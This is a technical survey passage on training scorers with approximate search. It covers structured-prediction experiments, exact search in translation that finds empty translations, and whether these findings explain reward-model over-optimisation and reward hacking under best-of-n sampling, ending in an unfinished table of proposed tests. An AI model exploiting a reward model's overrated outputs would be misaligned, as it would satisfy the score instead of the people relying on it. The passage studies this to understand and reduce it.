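Wainwright's estimator matches label frequencies, but a developer usually cares about mistakes in the final output. Stoyanov, Ropson and Eisner (2011), in *Empirical Risk Minimization of Graphical Model Parameters Given Approximate Inference*, proposed choosing parameters that minimise the loss of "the entire imperfect system". On synthetic data this sometimes cut test loss by an order of magnitude.

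Stoyanov and Eisner (2012) applied the method to real language tasks in *Minimum-Risk Training of Approximate CRF-Based NLP Systems*. During training, the program runs belief propagation, turns the resulting probabilities into a decision and computes the loss of that decision. It then works backwards through these steps, including every round of messages, to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss. This takes roughly twice as long as the forward computation. The loss can have many local minima, so training begins with a smoother objective and gradually shifts to the real one.

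One task was to predict the votes of members of the US Congress from their speeches in the debate. The model links representatives who refer to each other, since the wording of a reference often shows whether they agree. Stoyanov and Eisner tested sum-product belief propagation, which estimates the probability of each vote, and max-product belief propagation, which searches for the single best set of votes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

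| Training method | Tested with max-product | Tested with sum-product |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate likelihood | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Softmax-margin | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Loss of the system with max-product | **85.1** | 80.1 |
| Loss of the system with sum-product | 83.6 | **84.5** |

The figures in bold are from runs that used the same inference for training and testing. Softmax-margin training accounts for how serious each mistake is but not for the approximation, and it gained less than a point over likelihood training. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from training through the inference procedure, although the methods differ in other ways too. The weights trained for max-product lost 5 points when tested with sum-product, leaving them only slightly better than the softmax-margin weights.

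Matching the kind of inference used in training and prediction mattered less on the other two tasks, extracting details from seminar announcements and assigning topics to documents. Using the weights trained for the other kind of inference changed the score on these tasks by at most 0.6 points.

### A good pair can contain a bad scorer

Training of this kind fits the scorer and the search as a pair, and weights that work well in the pair may make a poor scorer on their own. The belief-propagation example is the extreme case. With weights (1, −1), the scorer ranks the wrong labelling first on both inputs, but the system makes no mistakes because the search's errors cancel the scorer's. If a developer replaced belief propagation with exact search, the system would get both inputs wrong. The weights (−1, 1) rank everything correctly but still fail with belief propagation.

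Whether training has fitted the wrong target therefore depends on how the scorer will be used. If the search will never change, it is sensible for the scorer to compensate for the search's errors, and Wainwright's result shows that this can work better than using the true model. But if someone later widens or replaces the search, or reads the score as a measure of quality, the compensation becomes a model error. Measuring accuracy with the original search would not reveal this error, because the scorer was trained to compensate for that search.

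### How often it happens

The constructed examples prove that these failures are possible, but they don't show how common the failures are, and small changes to the examples remove both. If the factor 0.95 in the belief-propagation example were 0.90, the weights (−1, 1) would be right under both methods. If the largest number in each triangle input were 7 instead of 4, the relaxation would return the correct answer with weights (1, 1, 1), because 7 is more than (7 + 3 + 3)/2 = 6.5. Kulesza and Pereira note that both examples involve strong edges.

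On real data, relaxations often return valid outputs with no fractions at all. Meshi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2015), in *Train and Test Tightness of LP Relaxations in Structured Prediction*, argue that training is part of the reason. They split the relaxed answer's lead over the correct output into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

score(relaxed) − score(correct) = [score(relaxed) − score(best valid)] + [score(best valid) − score(correct)]

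Training with relaxed inference reduces the total, including the first bracket, which is the amount by which allowing fractional solutions raises the score. Training with exact inference reduces only the second bracket and may leave the first one large.

The experiments partly support this. On Yeast, a dataset Finley and Joachims had used earlier, with 14 possible labels per item, the relaxation gave whole-number answers almost every time after relaxed training and almost never after exact training. With random weights, it never gave them in 20 trials. But on a dataset with six labels, and when separating horses from the background in photographs, whole-number answers were common after either kind of training.

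Whole-number answers can be wrong. When Meshi and colleagues trained on random labels, the relaxation still gave whole-number answers for every training example, because training had fitted the scorer to the search even though the labels contained nothing to learn. They also constructed a case in which a fractional answer still scores highest after relaxed training, though they call it far from natural. They note that real data are seldom algorithmically separable, so the perceptron bound for relaxed inference rarely applies as it stands.

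Martins and colleagues tested whether a parsing scorer trained with relaxed inference also works with exact inference. In Slovene, the relaxation gave fractional answers for 16.53% of words after exact training and 7.12% after relaxed training, so the scorer had adapted to the search. This adaptation did little harm, since switching scorers trained with the relaxation to exact inference at test time changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and Slovene, far less than the 5 points lost on the congressional votes.

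## Experiments that change the search and keep the scorer

When Martins and colleagues switched the search used with a trained parsing scorer, accuracy hardly changed. A year earlier, Finley and Joachims (2008) had found much larger effects in a broader version of this test, reported in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*. On each of six datasets, they trained scorers with five different inference methods, then used all five methods to make predictions from every scorer.

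The task was to decide which of 6 to 14 labels apply to an item, such as the topics of a news article. The scorer adds a term for each label that applies and for each pair of labels that apply together. With so few labels, a program can try every combination, so one of the five search methods was exact search. The second, greedy search, repeatedly flips whichever label raises the score most. The third was belief propagation, and the fourth took the higher-scoring answer from greedy search and belief propagation. The fifth was a linear-programming relaxation, which can leave a label undecided by setting it to one half.

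### Guarantees with too few outputs and too many

Finley and Joachims trained their scorers as structural support vector machines. This method looks for small weights with which the correct output beats every wrong output y by a margin that grows with how wrong y is:

score(correct) ≥ score(y) + loss(y) − ξ

The non-negative slack ξ measures how far a training example falls short of this requirement. Training minimises a combination of the average slack and the squared length of the weight vector. There are usually too many wrong outputs to list, so the program keeps a short working list. It searches for the output that violates the requirement most, adds it to the list, refits the weights, and repeats until the search finds no violation larger than a small tolerance.

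With exact search, this procedure is guaranteed to stop after a polynomial number of rounds, with final weights that meet every requirement to within the tolerance. The average slack is also an upper bound on the average training loss, because a wrong output ŷ that the system returns must score at least as high as the correct one. The requirement for ŷ then forces the slack ξ to be at least loss(ŷ).

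An overgenerating search, such as the relaxation, adds invalid outputs to the valid ones. It keeps the first two guarantees, and it keeps the third if the system also predicts with the relaxation. However, the weights must meet extra requirements for the fractional answers, which may make them worse for the original problem.

An undergenerating search such as greedy search or belief propagation, which can miss valid outputs, keeps only the first guarantee. It can overlook a violated requirement, and training then stops with that requirement still broken. A weaker bound is available if the search always achieves at least a fraction ρ of the best possible score. When the requirements hold with slack ξ and the system predicts with such a search, the training loss on an example is at most

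ξ + (1 − ρ) × score(correct).

The second term disappears when ρ = 1 and grows as the search gets worse.

### Twenty-five combinations

The table shows the results on Yeast, the dataset with 14 labels. Each number is the percentage of predicted labels that were wrong on test data, with a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Within each row, the search changes and the scorer stays the same.

| Search used in training | Greedy | Belief propagation | Better of the two | Exact | Relaxation |
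|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.62 | 21.77 | 21.58 | 21.62 | 24.42 |
| Belief propagation | 24.32 | 24.32 | 24.32 | 24.32 | 24.32 |
| Better of the two | 22.33 | 37.24 | 22.32 | 21.82 | 42.72 |
| Exact | 23.38 | 21.99 | 21.06 | **20.23** | **45.90** |
| Relaxation | 20.47 | 20.45 | 20.47 | 20.48 | 20.49 |

The scorer trained with exact search had a loss of 20.23 when exact search was also used for prediction, and 45.90 when the relaxation was used instead. The loss of the scorer trained with the relaxation stayed near 20.5 under all five searches. The pattern was the same on Mediamill, a multimedia dataset. Replacing exact search with the relaxation at prediction raised the loss of the scorer trained with exact search from 18.75 to 36.83, while the loss of the scorer trained with the relaxation stayed between 18.21 and 18.50.

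Meshi and colleagues later described the cause. Exact training does nothing to lower the scores of fractional answers, while relaxed training does lower them because an undecided label always counts as partly wrong. The relaxation left 84.30% of the Yeast labels undecided after exact training and 0.43% after relaxed training. A scorer can therefore be accurate on the outputs that its training search covered and badly wrong on others, and the errors don't show up until a different search reaches those outputs.

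In the belief-propagation row, the loss is the same under every search, so the fault is in the scorer. On Reuters, a set of news articles, the corresponding row is 15.80 throughout, which is exactly the loss from giving every article the same labels. During training, belief propagation often got stuck on poor labellings and so missed violated requirements, which made training stop too early. In a separate test on random problems, it had found the best labelling more often than greedy search, but its misses were larger. Greedy training produced a far better Reuters scorer, with a loss of 5.42 under exact prediction. For training, the size of a search's worst misses may therefore matter more than how often it succeeds.

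When training and prediction used the same search, exact search did significantly better than the relaxation on two datasets and significantly worse on two others. When prediction used exact search, the scorer trained with the relaxation did better than the one trained with exact search on one of the two artificial datasets (5.83 against 7.04, where lower is better) and worse on the other (8.94 against 6.86).

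### Training with a measured amount of search error

Greedy search and belief propagation miss the best output by amounts that the experimenter doesn't control. Finley and Joachims therefore built an artificial search for training that finds the best output, then returns a different one with about ρ times its score. They always used exact search for prediction, so any change in the test loss comes from the scorer.

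| ρ in training | Scene | Yeast | Reuters | Mediamill | Artificial 1 | Artificial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.06 | 20.23 | 5.59 | 18.75 | 6.86 | 7.04 |
| 0.95 | 10.72 | 20.98 | 5.68 | 19.66 | 6.64 | 7.90 |
| 0.90 | 10.74 | 20.14 | 5.51 | 17.84 | 13.19 | 8.84 |
| 0.70 | 11.08 | 26.26 | 6.28 | 30.01 | 8.69 | 11.57 |
| 0.50 | 12.28 | 22.31 | 5.69 | 30.42 | 10.92 | 13.68 |
| 0.00 | 71.00 | 45.36 | 58.65 | 34.75 | 36.84 | 50.01 |

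At ρ = 0.9, the loss on the four real datasets barely changed, and on three of them it was slightly lower than with exact training. The loss rose more on the artificial datasets. On the first, it nearly doubled at ρ = 0.9 but was back to 8.69 at ρ = 0.7, so the loss varies erratically with ρ.

The tolerance of inexact search on real data fits the perceptron results, which hold as long as the search returns some violation. An output with 90% of the top score will often be a violation too, so it can still be useful for training the scorer. Training goes wrong when the search returns harmless outputs while serious violations remain, as happened with belief propagation.

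### Exact search in machine translation

Labelling experiments can use exact search because there are few candidates. Stahlberg and Byrne extended exact search to neural translation, where the score is the log-probability of the whole sentence. They could then compare approximate and exact search on the same trained network.

Their depth-first search uses the log-probability of a translation found by beam search as its initial lower bound. It extends one unfinished translation at a time, always trying to end the sentence before trying to add a word. Each added word lowers the log-probability, so the search abandons any unfinished translation that falls below the bound. When it completes a translation with a higher log-probability than the bound, that value becomes the new bound. When no unfinished translation remains above the bound, the best translation found is the argmax.

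*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example from a Chinese-English translation system. The translation "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." has a log-probability of −9.60. The empty translation has a log-probability of −7.91, so it is about five times as probable. With −7.91 as the lower bound, the search program can discard the full translation and everything else that scores lower than the bound.

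Stahlberg and Byrne ran their comparison on all 2,169 sentences of an English-German news test.

| Search | Search errors | Empty translations | BLEU | Output length ÷ reference length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0.0% | 29.3 | 1.02 |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Exact | 0.0% | 51.8% | 2.1 | 0.06 |

Removing every search error made the system useless, because the argmax was often empty, including for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search never returned an empty translation, so every sentence with an empty argmax counts as a search error. These sentences account for 51.8 percentage points of beam search's 57.7% error rate. When the argmax was not empty, beam search was fairly good at finding it, succeeding about 88% of the time.

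Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower and still left search errors on 53.62% of sentences. BLEU fell as the beam grew because the translations became too short. Better networks reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. The strongest system tested reached 31.7 BLEU with a beam of 10, but its most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences.

### How much of the fault is length

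Stahlberg and Byrne next restricted the length of the translations. This made exact search much slower, so they stopped each search after a day and reported results for the 48.3% of sentences whose searches finished. These sentences were easier, as the higher BLEU scores show.

| What the search maximises | Beam search, k = 10 | Exact search |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 37.0 | 27.2 |
| Log-probability, at the length beam search chose | 37.0 | 37.0 |
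| Log-probability, at the human translation's length | – | 37.9 |
| Log-probability divided by length | 36.3 | 36.4 |

On these sentences, exact search lowered BLEU by 9.8 points, and fixing the length of the translation recovered the full loss. Setting a minimum length was not enough, because when translations had to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were still only 30 to 50% as long as the source. Log-probability was higher for short translations in general, and the empty translation was the extreme case.

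Dividing the score by length also brought the translations back to about the right size. Exact search still fell short of the best beam-search result, 36.4 against 37.0, and Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that this remedy leaves the underlying modelling problem in place. But beam search did no better than exact search when both used the length-adjusted score. The 0.6-point gap therefore comes from the change of scorer, and exact search is no longer harmful on these sentences once length is accounted for.

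Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable translation of each length up to 12 tokens. These translations were nearly always fluent and relevant when the length allowed a complete sentence. Choosing the highest-scoring translation worked among translations of equal length but failed across different lengths.

### Why a narrow beam does better

Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty translation as a failure of the model, and find it unsatisfactory that a translation system needs "just the right amount of beam search errors". Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, propose instead that beam search has a useful preference built into it. They define the surprisal of a token as its negative log-probability, written u, and study searches that maximise

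log p(y) − λ Σₜ (uₜ − the smallest surprisal available at step t)².

The second term penalises every departure from the most probable next token. When λ = 0, the method is ordinary exact search. As λ grows without limit, the penalty rules out all departures, and the exact solution becomes the output of greedy search. Extending the formula to sets of k outputs gives beam search.

This result explains little by itself, since a large enough penalty for leaving the greedy path will reproduce it. Meister and colleagues make a more substantive claim about why the penalty helps. They argue that beam search favours sentences that spread information evenly, which psycholinguists have proposed people also prefer. For example, English speakers often keep the optional "that" in "the family that you cook for", which avoids packing too much information into the next word.

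An empty translation is as uneven as possible because all its surprisal falls on one token. Another of their penalties is the sum of the squared surprisals. In the Thai example, this penalty would be 7.91², or 62.6, for the empty translation. If the 12-token translation spread its surprisal of 9.60 perfectly evenly, its penalty would be 12 × 0.8², or 7.7. With λ = 1, the full translation would then win with a score of −17.3, against −70.5 for the empty one.

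In experiments by Meister and colleagues, a suitable penalty brought exact search close to the quality of the best beam search. It also preserved quality with wide beams. In English-French translation, widening an ordinary beam from 5 to 500 cut BLEU from 36.42 to 14.66, but with the penalties it stayed at about 36 or above. Dividing by length alone gave a BLEU of 35.11 at width 500, so the preference for evenness added only about one point. The penalties that measure evenness most directly performed worst. The researchers suggest this is because those penalties don't penalise high surprisal itself. It is therefore unclear whether the gain comes from evenness or merely from avoiding very improbable tokens.

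Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the single most probable translation is the wrong thing to search for. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example of how the most probable sequence can be unrepresentative. Suppose each step produces A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise. Over 100 steps, the most probable sequence is all As, but it occurs only about once in five billion draws, and nearly all draws contain roughly 80 As.

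Eikema and Aziz found that translation models behave similarly. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. For English-German news, all 1,000 were different for 46.7% of sentences, and together they covered less than a tenth of the total probability on average. An empty translation appeared at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair, but for those sentences it appeared only 1.2 times in 1,000 on average. The samples also matched the lengths and word patterns of human translations better than beam-search outputs did. This suggests that the models had learned a good deal about translation, and that searching for the most probable output had selected one of their rare mistakes.

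Their alternative is minimum Bayes risk decoding. It draws S translations and returns the one that is most similar to the rest on average:

ŷ = the sampled h with the highest (1/S) Σₛ similarity(yₛ, h).

An empty translation does badly here because it resembles none of the others. The methods were compared on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation. With 30 samples, the new method averaged 26.0 on the Nepali and Sinhala tests, while beam search averaged 24.3. On English-German news, the new method scored 31.5 and beam search 34.9. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which also used METEOR to choose its outputs.

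Yoshida and colleagues offer an explanation for why the most probable output is so bad. Its low probability alone doesn't explain this, since a perfect translation can be just as improbable. Suppose that a sentence has 20 equally good translations and that a fraction ε of the training examples are corrupted, each replaced by one of 10 bad outputs. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the good translations are more probable as long as ε is below one third. Now suppose that there are 2¹⁰⁰ good outputs, as there might be for the abstract of a scientific paper. The most probable output is then bad unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if only one training example in a trillion were corrupted, an exact search would return a bad output, although random sampling would produce one only once in a trillion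 draws on average.

Searching for the maximum brings out repetitive errors but removes varied ones. If each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled, the most probable story has no misspellings, even though a sampled story has ten on average and only about one in 38,000 has none.

This account predicts that exact search does less harm when there are few acceptable answers. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) confirmed this in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* by comparing translation with grammatical error correction, where a sentence usually has few good corrections. They found frequent search errors, bad argmaxes and losses from wide beams in translation but not in error correction.

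Training methods also affect how often the highest-scoring translation is empty. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that this happened for 64.70% of English-German sentences in a standard system. The figure was 34.85% without label smoothing, a common technique that trains the network to give every token some probability. It dropped to 0.93% when they added machine-made translations of the training sentences to the data. The three systems' BLEU scores were 27.22, 26.76 and 28.06, so ordinary testing would have shown little sign of such a large change in the scorer. Removing the empty outputs would still not guarantee a good ranking, since Yan and colleagues found that leading systems ordered the top ten translations for each sentence about as well as chance.

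Under all of these accounts, ranking an empty translation first is a model error if the score is meant to measure quality, even when every probability is correct. They differ on whether to improve the probabilities or maximise something else, and both approaches have worked to some extent.

### The most probable outputs of large language models

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search from these older translation systems to LLaMA-7B, a general language model, using 1,000 written instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The non-empty responses were often good, but Alpaca's most probable response to 46 of the prompts was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. LLaMA's non-empty responses mostly came from factual questions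 with a single answer, which again fits the explanation based on the number of acceptable answers.

These models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Zenn and Geiping (2026) provide the broadest recent evidence in *When are likely answers right?*. They tested eight ways of generating text on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, programming and instruction-following, using Qwen and Olmo models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared the probability of the responses with whether they were correct, but did not compute the exact argmax.

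The correlation between a response's probability and its correctness depended on which responses were compared. Across different questions in a benchmark, more probable responses were usually correct more often, especially for models trained further after the initial text-prediction stage. But a search chooses among responses to one question. Among those, the correlation varied around an average of zero on every benchmark except MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, where it was positive. Much of the correlation across questions may therefore reflect how easy each question is, which doesn't help a search choose among responses to the same question.

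Changing the settings of a generation method almost always changed the probability of its outputs, but higher probability came with lower accuracy about as often as with higher accuracy. No method reliably beat ordinary sampling at low temperature, which favours probable tokens at each step. The study is a limited test of search because it used beams no wider than three, with a length correction, and capped responses at 3,072 tokens.

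Some methods that favour probable responses work well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a method that samples whole responses in proportion to pᵅ, where p is the probability the model assigns to a response and α is greater than 1. This makes probable responses more common without always choosing the most probable one. With no extra training, the method matched and sometimes beat a leading reinforcement-learning method on reasoning tasks.

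Zenn and Geiping give a formula that helps to reconcile this success with their own results. As α rises, the expected accuracy on a question changes at the rate

d(accuracy)/dα = Cov(correct, log p),

where the covariance is over responses drawn at the current α. Favouring probable responses thus helps on questions where correct responses tend to be more probable, and hurts on those where they tend to be less so. In their tests, methods of this kind reliably found more probable responses and did best on MATH500, but those responses were not always more accurate elsewhere.

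Reasoning models add another complication because they write out their working before they answer. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) distinguishes the probability of a complete response from that of its final answer, which is the sum over all the reasoning that leads to it. If one line of reasoning with a probability of 3% ends in the answer 12, and 40 others with probabilities of 1% each end in 15, the most probable response ends in 12, but 15 has a total probability of 40%. A majority vote over sampled responses would usually find 15. Zenn and Geiping found that a plain majority vote over low-temperature samples did better than one weighted towards probable responses.

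Very low probability can still help identify wrong answers. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) used log-probability thresholds to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Raising a low threshold improved accuracy, because very improbable answers were often wrong, but accuracy fell once the threshold passed −1.0. The paper recommends using probability to filter out bad answers rather than maximising it.

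Some studies have applied the older tests directly. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o mini's answer to a puzzle had a log-probability 19.8 higher than the reference answer's. By Ng's test, the fault was in the scorer. The paper also suggests that greedy search is good at finding the most probable answer, but this comparison can't establish that, because a third answer might score higher than both.

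*Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that when large language models translate, beam search with a beam of five consistently gives better translations than sampling, but is slower. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that widening the beam on harder reasoning tests left performance unchanged or made it worse.

*Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) kept the search and changed the scorer, the reverse of the usual experiment. With the original model, beam search with a beam size of five produced worse translations than best-of-10 sampling. After the model was trained to make its probabilities follow translation quality more closely, the same beam search performed about as well as best-of-100 sampling, with a small fraction of the computation.

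## Which of these results carry over to reward models

The failures of the perceptron and belief propagation arose in systems that had the correct output for every training example and ran a search during training. Developers train reward models differently, so the older results may not explain over-optimisation.

Two works partly connect the fields. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of ways to generate text, groups best-of-n with the reranking methods of older translation systems. It also notes that a learned reward typically differs from the true one, especially on text unlike the training data. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a mismatch between training and use, but in the language model. Reinforcement learning tunes that model to write one good response, although best-of-n will sample many. Neither work addresses whether the theory of training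 with inexact search applies to reward models. The answer given here, including the four predictions below, is therefore an inference from the two literatures, not a published result.

### Two ways to train a scorer

| | Perceptron or structural support vector machine | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the training outputs | A search that uses the current scorer | Usually language models, sampled before training |
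| Search inside training | Yes, on every example | No |
| Correct output known | Yes | No, only which of two responses a judge preferred |
| Scorer | Weighted sum of fixed features | Weighted sum of features that the network learns |

The difference in the third row is large. Daumé and colleagues specify that Searn, for example, needs a loss that a program can compute for any output, but developers build reward models because they have no such loss.

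The difference in the last row is smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues write the reward model's score as a weighted sum of the numbers that the network computes from the prompt and response, of which there are 4,096 in the language model LLaMA 7B. If those features stay fixed, training is logistic regression on differences between features. Let Δ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. A training step of size c then changes the weights by

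w ← w + c · σ(−w · Δ) · Δ.

The perceptron adds the same kind of difference, but always in full. Here the factor σ(−w · Δ) scales the difference, and it is 0.5 when the two responses tie, 0.12 when the preferred one leads by 2 points and 0.007 when it leads by 5. A pair that the scorer already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly changes the weights. With fixed features the loss is convex, so small enough steps can't cycle forever as the perceptron did on "fruit flies fly .". Developers usually train the whole network, which removes this guarantee.

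Training a reward model once on a fixed set of comparisons involves no search for an argmax, so no search error can be mistaken for a ranking error during training. The perceptron and belief-propagation failures therefore do not apply directly to such a model.

### Errors on outputs that nobody compared

The undergenerating case of Finley and Joachims does apply to reward models, because in both cases training stops while some requirements are still violated and undetected. A reward model's only requirements are the comparisons it is trained on, and ordinary training doesn't search for the missing ones.

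The "fruit flies" sentence shows what can go wrong. Suppose that developers train the same two-feature scorer as a reward model, with weight a for a noun following a noun and weight b for the full stop following a verb. Two comparisons prefer the correct tags, N N V, to N N N. One prefers them to N V N, and none involves N V V. The total loss is

2 log(1 + e^(a − b)) + log(1 + e^(−a − b)).

Training keeps raising b, while a settles at −½ log 2, or about −0.35. The loss approaches zero and the scorer gets every comparison right. But N V V scores b and the correct tags score b − 0.35, so exact search returns the wrong tags, even though the judge made no mistakes and no search failed. Adding one comparison with N V V would correct the scorer, because the weights would then grow in the direction of (1, 2), which ranks the correct tags first.

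Sampling leaves similar gaps in real training data. Suppose a reward model overrates one type of bad response, which the base policy writes once in 10,000 samples. A training set of 50,000 pairs contains about ten such responses, in 0.02% of the pairs. With best-of-4, one appears among the samples on 0.04% of prompts. With best-of-1,000, one appears on 9.5% of prompts, and is returned whenever it has the highest score. The error would barely change average accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

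### When the comparisons come from a search

Preference datasets often contain responses from models other than the one whose outputs the reward model will score. Liu and colleagues illustrate this by comparing Flan-T5-XXL with GPT-4. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls reliance on such data a major bottleneck because of this mismatch.

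Another common method puts a search into data collection. A language model writes N responses, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a reward model learns from these pairs. They begin with a simplified version in which the rejected response is a fresh sample from the base policy. With unlimited data, the learned score of a response y is

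log [ P(y is the best of N) / P(y is one sample) ] + a constant,

which ranks responses exactly as the judge does. A larger N widens the gaps between scores, which makes the ranking easier to learn, but it narrows the range of comparisons. If a model writes four responses equally often, the two worst meet in one comparison in 12 when N = 2, and in one in 768 when N = 8.

Experiments by Pukdee and colleagues partly confirm this trade-off. On synthetic data with 131,072 comparisons, reward models trained with N = 2 were up to 10% more accurate than those trained with N = 8. On real prompts, the smaller N never overtook the larger one, and 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2.

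Unlike a search that maximises the learned score, this search maximises the judge's preference, so it doesn't favour responses that the reward model overrates. If developers collect judgements on the outputs of the learned-score search and retrain the reward model on them, training includes an argmax, and search errors can again cause the problem they cause for the perceptron.

Researchers in structured prediction had already tried both kinds of data collection. *Output Space Search for Structured Prediction* (2012) runs a search guided by the true loss, then trains a cost function to rank outputs as that loss did. Such data may miss outputs that a search would reach only if a faulty cost function guided it. *Deep Value Networks Learn to Evaluate and Iteratively Refine Structured Outputs* (2017) trains a network to predict an output's true value. Its training data include outputs found by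 searching with a slightly older copy of the network, and outputs for which the network's predictions are most wrong. This is close to retraining a reward model on the outputs that search finds, except that a program can compute the true values from the known answers.

### Calibration at the top of the scale

A reward model is calibrated on pairs if its predicted probabilities match how often judges prefer each response. For example, among pairs where it gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, judges prefer the first response 70% of the time. The score for a single response can't be interpreted this way, so a system that needs the probability that a response is correct must add a separate calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains.

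Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) also prove in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration about which of several responses is best. In a variant of one of their examples, a third of judges rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and the rest divide evenly among the other four orders. Every pair then splits 50–50, so a reward model calibrated on pairs gives all three responses the same score. The usual extension of Bradley–Terry to several responses then gives each a one-in-three chance of being ranked first, but B comes first for one judge in six, and A and C for five in twelve each.

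Thies and colleagues measured this second kind of calibration on RewardBench 2, a test by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). In most of its tasks, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Better-calibrated models usually had higher accuracy. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Four candidates are too few to reveal much about the rare responses that best-of-1,000 can find.

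Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them can't improve it. Balashankar and colleagues, for example, replace each score with the share of the base policy's responses that score lower. They report that this reduces reward hacking in reinforcement learning, but best-of-n would still pick the same response for each prompt.

For best-of-n, the useful question is how good the top-scoring responses really are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, define Q(u) as the average true reward of responses at the score percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

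∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

As n grows, the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ shifts towards the highest scores. At n = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. If Q never falls as the score rises, drawing more samples never lowers the expected true reward. Over-optimisation in best-of-n therefore requires a range of scores in which higher-scoring responses are worse on average.

Gui and colleagues looked for such stretches with 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on a code-writing task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than responses in general. Average ranking accuracy predicted where limiting n would help about as well as this tail measure did, so it is more informative in practice than the theory guarantees. But with only 32 responses per prompt, they couldn't measure what happens at much larger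 n.

### Four predictions

If gaps in the training comparisons cause over-optimisation, four things should follow.

1. More search raises the score and exposes overrated outputs that training never penalised. True reward falls once these outputs win often enough. Given the proof in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfect ranking is optimal, a fall in expected true reward as n grows is evidence of model error.

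2. A scorer works best with the search that supplied its training outputs, and worse when the search changes. The evidence on matching is mixed. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can give much worse results when the reward model and the language model come from different model families, although this concerns the networks' origins more than the source of the comparisons. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), training a small language model, Phi-2, on comparisons of its own responses made it worse, while comparisons of other models' responses improved it. That study trained the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

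3. Training on what a stronger search finds removes those errors. The extra pairs should contain bad responses that the current scorer rates above better ones, as the added pairs in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) are designed to do.

4. Learning from search failures as if they were misrankings damages the scorer, as invalid updates did in the perceptron. This should be a weaker effect in reward models, because the logistic loss makes only small changes when the preferred response already leads comfortably. A false label is more dangerous. If a system marks a sound partial solution as bad only because its search failed to complete it, the scorer learns to underrate good work.

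### Disappointment without a mismatch

The rival explanation does not depend on a mismatch between training and use. The highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck, so the response that receives it tends to be worse than its score suggests. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the top scores of correct and incorrect responses. An incorrect response can win even when incorrect responses score lower on average, if their scores vary enough.

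However, disappointment does not imply that true reward declines. Gui and colleagues show that independent Gaussian errors never make expected true reward fall as n grows, but errors that have heavier tails or are larger for bad responses can. A rise and fall in true reward is therefore compatible with both explanations.

Theory suggests that the amount of training data could help to separate search error from model error. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a matched case in which the same base policy supplies the candidates in training and in use, and every response is either good or bad. If at least 10% of the policy's responses to each prompt are good, 47 candidates will include a good one with at least 99% probability. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can then pick a good one as reliably as required, given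 enough candidates and training data, exactly when the set of possible reward functions is not too flexible. The amount of data needed may depend on the number of candidates, so data sufficient for choosing among 47 may not be enough for 4,700. Training and use must therefore match in the number of candidates as well as their source.

A mismatch can persist even with the usual statistical precautions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a straight-line model is used to choose a treatment. The model is accurate and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments, but it recommends a treatment in a region with little data, where the real benefit is zero. Sample splitting, which uses separate data to choose the treatment and to estimate its benefit, doesn't remove the error, because a straight line doesn't match the real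 benefits in that region.

This suggests tests for reward models. The expected results below are inferences, and each test requires a measure of true reward.

| Test | If gaps in training cause the decline | If independent noise causes it |
|---|---|---|
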